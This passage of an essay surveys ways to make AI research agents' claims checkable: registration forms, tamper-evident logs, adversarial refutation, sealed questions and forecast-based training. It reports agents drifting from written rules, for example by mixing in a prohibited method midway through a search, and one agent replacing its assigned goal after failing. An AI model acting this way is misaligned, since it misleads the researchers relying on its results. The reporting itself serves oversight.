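The wait is short by the standards of other checks. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5 for the next eligible model. The longest gap, over the winter, was seven weeks. In the cancer project, review of a registered report took an average of 19 weeks. A narrower rule means a longer wait. Google's eligible models came 89 days apart in the spring of 2026, and the second, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave no usable results in the diet task. A researcher who had registered only Google's models for that task would still have been waiting.

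A researcher could also evade the rule by registering many configurations privately and reporting the one that worked. If she registered all 11, she would again succeed on most models in the diet task. Thomas and colleagues reply that ordinary preregistration has the same weakness and that registries limit it. AsPredicted, a registration site, blocks near-duplicate plans, and the OSF makes plans public after a delay. Both measures help only if someone checks the registered plans. Readers also can't always repeat the confirmatory run, because companies withdraw old models. *RegCheck* (2026) warns that providers of chat products may change the underlying model without notice. Researchers should therefore record the exact version and publish every answer it gave.

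Human labels offer a different safeguard, and for many tasks a stronger one. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels and no model labels kept the false positive rate at around 10%, against 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections brought the rate for mixed labels down to the intended level, but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. A small human sample also misses many real effects. The nutritionist could combine the two safeguards by weighing the food of 100 participants, registering a minimum accuracy on those cases, and accepting the next model only if it meets that standard. This would test whether the model can judge calories at all, which the protocol alone cannot do.

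## Registering, logging and sealing the work of AI research agents

Waiting for the next model works because nobody can experiment on a model before its release. Most research with AI agents has no such barrier, since the data are already on a disk and another attempt costs pennies. Researchers have also proposed making the resulting claims checkable by registering the plan, logging every attempt, requiring attempts at refutation, or hiding the answer until the agent has finished.

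### A form for experiments on agents

Vaccaro has written a registration form for experiments that use language models in place of human participants. She lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust until the expected result appears. Some are familiar from psychology, such as which outliers to drop. Others arise because the participant is a program, such as the model version, the order of the instructions, how much computation the agent may use, and whether to retry when it refuses to answer.

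She showed how much these choices matter by testing for anchoring, people's tendency to pull an estimate towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for 2,430 versions of one experiment. On her index, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The versions' scores ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present their agreement as a robustness check.

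On the form, researchers give the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, the statistical test and how they will handle refusals. If they plan to try several models or prompts, they must list them all in advance and report them all. They can also register a rule for adapting the study, such as lengthening the context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. They must disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development and whether the results shaped their hypotheses.

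Some economists doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary. This is a good answer for researchers who might fool themselves, but a weaker one for those who register only after a private search, because outsiders can't verify what they disclose about it. The next-model protocol doesn't depend on honest disclosure.

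### A register for machine-made hypotheses

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public register for hypotheses that AI systems generate. A system would have to file each hypothesis in a machine-readable format before it ran any simulation or automated laboratory test. Software can file an entry automatically, so registration would take almost no work and skipping it would have to be deliberate.

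The register would also preserve failures, which journals tend to leave out and which could help train later models. In one chemistry study that Bisht and colleagues cite, a model predicted 52.9% of reactions correctly before further training. Training on 22 successful reactions raised this to 54.9%, and a method that added 748 artificially generated failures raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, training on successes alone did better, so failures seem to help most where successes are rare.

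Their own experiment suggests another use for the register. They asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses based on 102 scientific papers. For the materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. If agents in many laboratories test nearly the same idea, one may succeed by luck, and a shared register would let readers find the others' failures.

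The register would need to include the analysis plan as well as the hypothesis. An agent that registers only "more vitamin D goes with less depression" can still choose the patients, the control variables and the measure of depression. Agents have used this freedom to find effects in random data. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to get people to agree on a central register and comply with it.

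### Recording the whole search

An alternative is to let the agent search freely and record everything it tries. Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested this approach. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, describes four ingredients:

- An instruction contract, a written document that states the goal, the rules and the number of attempts.
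- An evaluator, a program that scores each attempt on fixed data and that the agent may not change.
- A single script, the only file the agent may edit.
- A log that records every attempt with its score, including those that failed or crashed.

The agent edits the script, runs the evaluator, and keeps the change if the score improves. The researcher then tests the final script once on data that the agent never had. Shin compares the arrangement to a pre-analysis plan, except that the record is automatic and complete.

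He applied it to combining 23 professionals' forecasts of euro area economic growth into one, which is hard because a simple average is difficult to beat. He ran three separate searches with Claude Opus 4.6 on data up to 2016, and assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches ended. The table gives the typical forecast error relative to the simple average, so lower is better.

| | Attempts | Error on search data | Error on new data |
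|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best earlier method on the search data | – | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Search 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Search 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Search 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three searches looked successful on the old data, but the third did worse than the simple average on the new data. The second remained the best, although its improvement shrank from 49% to 19%. With only 36 quarters of new data, none of the improvements was statistically significant (p = 0.13 for the second search).

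The log helps to explain the third result. The contract prohibited the agent from combining the chosen method with others, but encouraged it to try "more radical approaches" if it got stuck. At attempt 138 the agent began mixing in a second method, which improved its score on the old data. On the new data, however, the final version's error was 9% higher than that of the simple average, compared with 2% higher for a version without the mixture. A reader who saw only the final script would not know that the agent had departed from its instructions, or when.

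Shin warns that the new data may not be entirely new to a language model, because its training data could include accounts of the pandemic slump. An agent with internet access could also download the later figures. He recommends cutting off that access during the search.

A log can also be edited afterwards. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, guard against this with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. Their laboratory recorded the hashes of its plans, data and scripts before running a registered test in a study of Chinese funding guidelines. The test failed, and the laboratory stopped the project as its plan required. The laboratory was observing itself and had no comparison group, so the case shows only that such a rule can be followed even when it ends a project. The hashes also don't cover text that a researcher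 pastes directly into an outside model, because the system has no record of it.

### Asking an agent to break the result

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that a result from an agent's data analysis should count as incomplete until it comes with a serious attempt to refute it. They gave two agents data from the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relation. Both agents had to use defensible methods, and each reached the result it was assigned.

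The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent found that depression scores fell by 0.0045 points for each extra unit of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second estimated a rise of 0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0050 to 0.0060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect. The example still supports the warning about selective analysis, since a reader given only one report would reach a conclusion that depended on which report it was.

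The remedy can also fail, because an agent that can try hundreds of analyses will usually find one that gives a nonsignificant result. The second agent was in effect a refuter, and it "refuted" the claim by finding such an analysis. Someone other than the claim's author therefore needs to commit in advance to which tests count and what result would refute the claim.

POPPER, an existing system, limits false positives however many valid tests an AI agent runs. It designs a sequence of tests that a hypothesis should pass if it is true, and converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when no effect exists. It then multiplies the e-values together. If no effect exists, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Fa and Culjak report that POPPER matched expert bioinformaticians at validating hypotheses in a fraction of the time. But it works only with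 existing databases, so it can't run the new experiments needed to settle many biological claims.

Fa and Culjak want journals to require a runnable copy of each analysis and encourage referees to use agents to check it. They argue that scientists skipped such checks mainly because of the time involved, and that this excuse weakens when an agent can do them almost for free.

### Hiding the answer

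Some developers test AI research systems by submitting machine-written papers to conferences without telling the referees. Acceptance is weak evidence, because the developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 such submissions give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The answers were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the expected data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credits, computing time and full access to the web for each question.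 The papers' authors then graded its work as conference referees would.

The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering but dropped promising ideas after small tests and left more than half of their credits unspent. On the second question, the agent's early detectors failed, so it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. A repeat of this question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

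The graders were co-authors of the study, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were publicly sceptical of claims about runaway AI progress. Bias probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the agents' own review step, which saw only the finished paper, never accepted a draft either. Two papers are still too few to generalise from.

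Sealing is more a test of whether an agent can do research than of whether one of its claims is true. Each test also needs willing experts and days of their time. A question can be used only until its answer is published, so the question from the personas paper can no longer be used.

### When a commitment binds an agent

Commitments bind human researchers in large part because of circumstances that nobody designed. Most of these circumstances disappear when an AI agent does the research, though each has a possible substitute.

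| What restrains a human researcher | What changes with an agent | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| New data are costly | Another analysis costs pennies | Data that do not exist yet or that someone else holds |
| Attempts are few, and colleagues may know of them | Thousands of attempts can stay private | An automatic log that the agent cannot edit |
| Researchers generally understand what a plan means | Agents can drift from written instructions | Limits enforced by code |
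| A reputation lasts for a career | A session ends, and a new model replaces the old one | A named person or company that answers for the result |

The first substitute matters most, because one valid, registered test on new patients keeps the usual 5% false positive rate however many analyses an agent has tried on old data. The log is not needed for this, but it helps to explain how the agent arrived at its analysis.

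An accurate log can still mislead if the results aren't tested on unseen data. A researcher can run the agent unlogged until she finds a prompt that works, then log only a new run with that prompt. Held-back data also becomes a weaker check when it is reused. If she runs 20 separate searches and tests each winner once on the same held-back data, she has 20 chances of a false positive. Whoever holds the data therefore has to count the requests to test on it and publish the number.

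Written rules are also weak. Besides the drift Shin recorded, Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents ignored limits on paper length and rules on how long to explore. The agents in ReplicatorBench wrote their plans when they already had the data, so the plans could not constrain them much either. The program should enforce any rule that matters, for example by preventing the agent from reading a file until it has submitted its plan.

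An AI agent has no career to lose, so the consequences have to fall on whoever runs it. Bisht and colleagues expect the person, group or company that created the system to be responsible for its results, at least at first. The register would also have to identify the responsible party, since otherwise one operator could file under many names.

Forecasts meet these conditions more easily than statistical findings. If an agent states in October that there is a 70% chance of an interest rate cut by December, nobody can check the answer early, and the outcome arrives on a known date without a replication team. The Brier score also removes the incentive to exaggerate. For an agent that believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

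q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. The remaining danger is selection. An operator with 32 accounts could cover every combination of answers to five yes-or-no questions and later advertise the account that got all five right. The register must therefore keep every forecast, with no option to delete one.

The same approach suits ordinary tasks if someone states the criteria for success first. A company might ask an agent to make a program run 20% faster while still passing all its tests. The agent should not be able to edit the tests, just as Shin's agent could not edit the evaluator. It also should not write its own criteria unsupervised, because it could choose ones that are easy to meet. The original goal needs to be on record too. In the detector example, the agent replaced "build a detector" with "show that none can exist", much as some trials switch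 outcomes, and the graders could see the change because they had set the question.

### Training on outcomes that arrive late

Developers can also use late checks to train a model. In reinforcement learning, they give the model a numerical reward for its answers and adjust the model to increase that reward. For a forecasting question, the reward can be a score calculated once the outcome is known. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) described an early method for training a model on real outcomes without human forecasts.

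Later work reports sizeable gains. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues showed a model only information from before each event and rewarded it according to what happened. Its Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it beat a model about seven times its size. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.190 for seven training runs combined, after training on about 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions.

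In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches for its own evidence, using more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. With 265 test questions, a gap of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. The agent's more convincing advantage is that each forecast cost about 5% as much.

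Developers can use all of these methods without waiting for future events, by choosing questions that have already resolved and hiding everything published afterwards. They have to hide it thoroughly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which generates training questions from daily news, notes that online search can leak the outcome of a past event into a test. A model rewarded on leaked answers learns to find them, which won't help it predict events that have not happened. Afifi and colleagues use several layers of filtering for this reason.

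In principle, developers could reward a model in the same way for judging which scientific findings will replicate, or for stating honest confidence in its own findings. But there are few outcomes to train on. The trading bots described earlier learned from 402 replications, while forecasting projects have thousands of resolved questions and can add more every day. An agent could instead predict the results of experiments that laboratories are about to run. Those predictions would be checked within weeks or months, without anyone repeating an old study.

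### Can a register keep up?

The obvious objection to registering, logging and sealing agents' work is its volume. Shin's three searches, for one small forecasting problem, produced 661 attempts. A thousand such projects would produce 661,000, more than the roughly half a million studies that ClinicalTrials.gov collected in its first 25 years. Regulators and journals have struggled to enforce the rules for trials, which are far fewer and cost far more. Bisht and colleagues expect autonomous systems to generate findings much faster than peer reviewers can assess them, and false positives to increase as a result.

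A reader needs only the register entry for the claim she is about to rely on, and the attempts behind it can stay in a log attached to that entry. Software can compare a finished report with its plan, a task that took Goldacre's team hours per trial by hand. The reader also needs to know how many tests the agent ran so that she can choose a significance threshold. If it ran 661 separate tests and reported the best, she can apply a simple correction and ask for a p-value below 0.05/661, or about 0.00008.

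Fa and Culjak also reply that agents make claims both easier to produce and easier to refute. This is true when a check requires reanalyzing existing data, but not when it requires a physical experiment, such as making a new battery material, which can take months however many agents are available.

Chance false positives would still accumulate under registration, and readers could discount them only if the register also included the tests that found nothing. Agents could report such results more reliably than the sponsors of clinical trials do, because the program that files the plan can also post the result as soon as the test finishes. But this works only if operators use the register. Journals, funders and companies would have to refuse claims without an entry, as medical editors did with unregistered trials, and check that the entries matched the claims.
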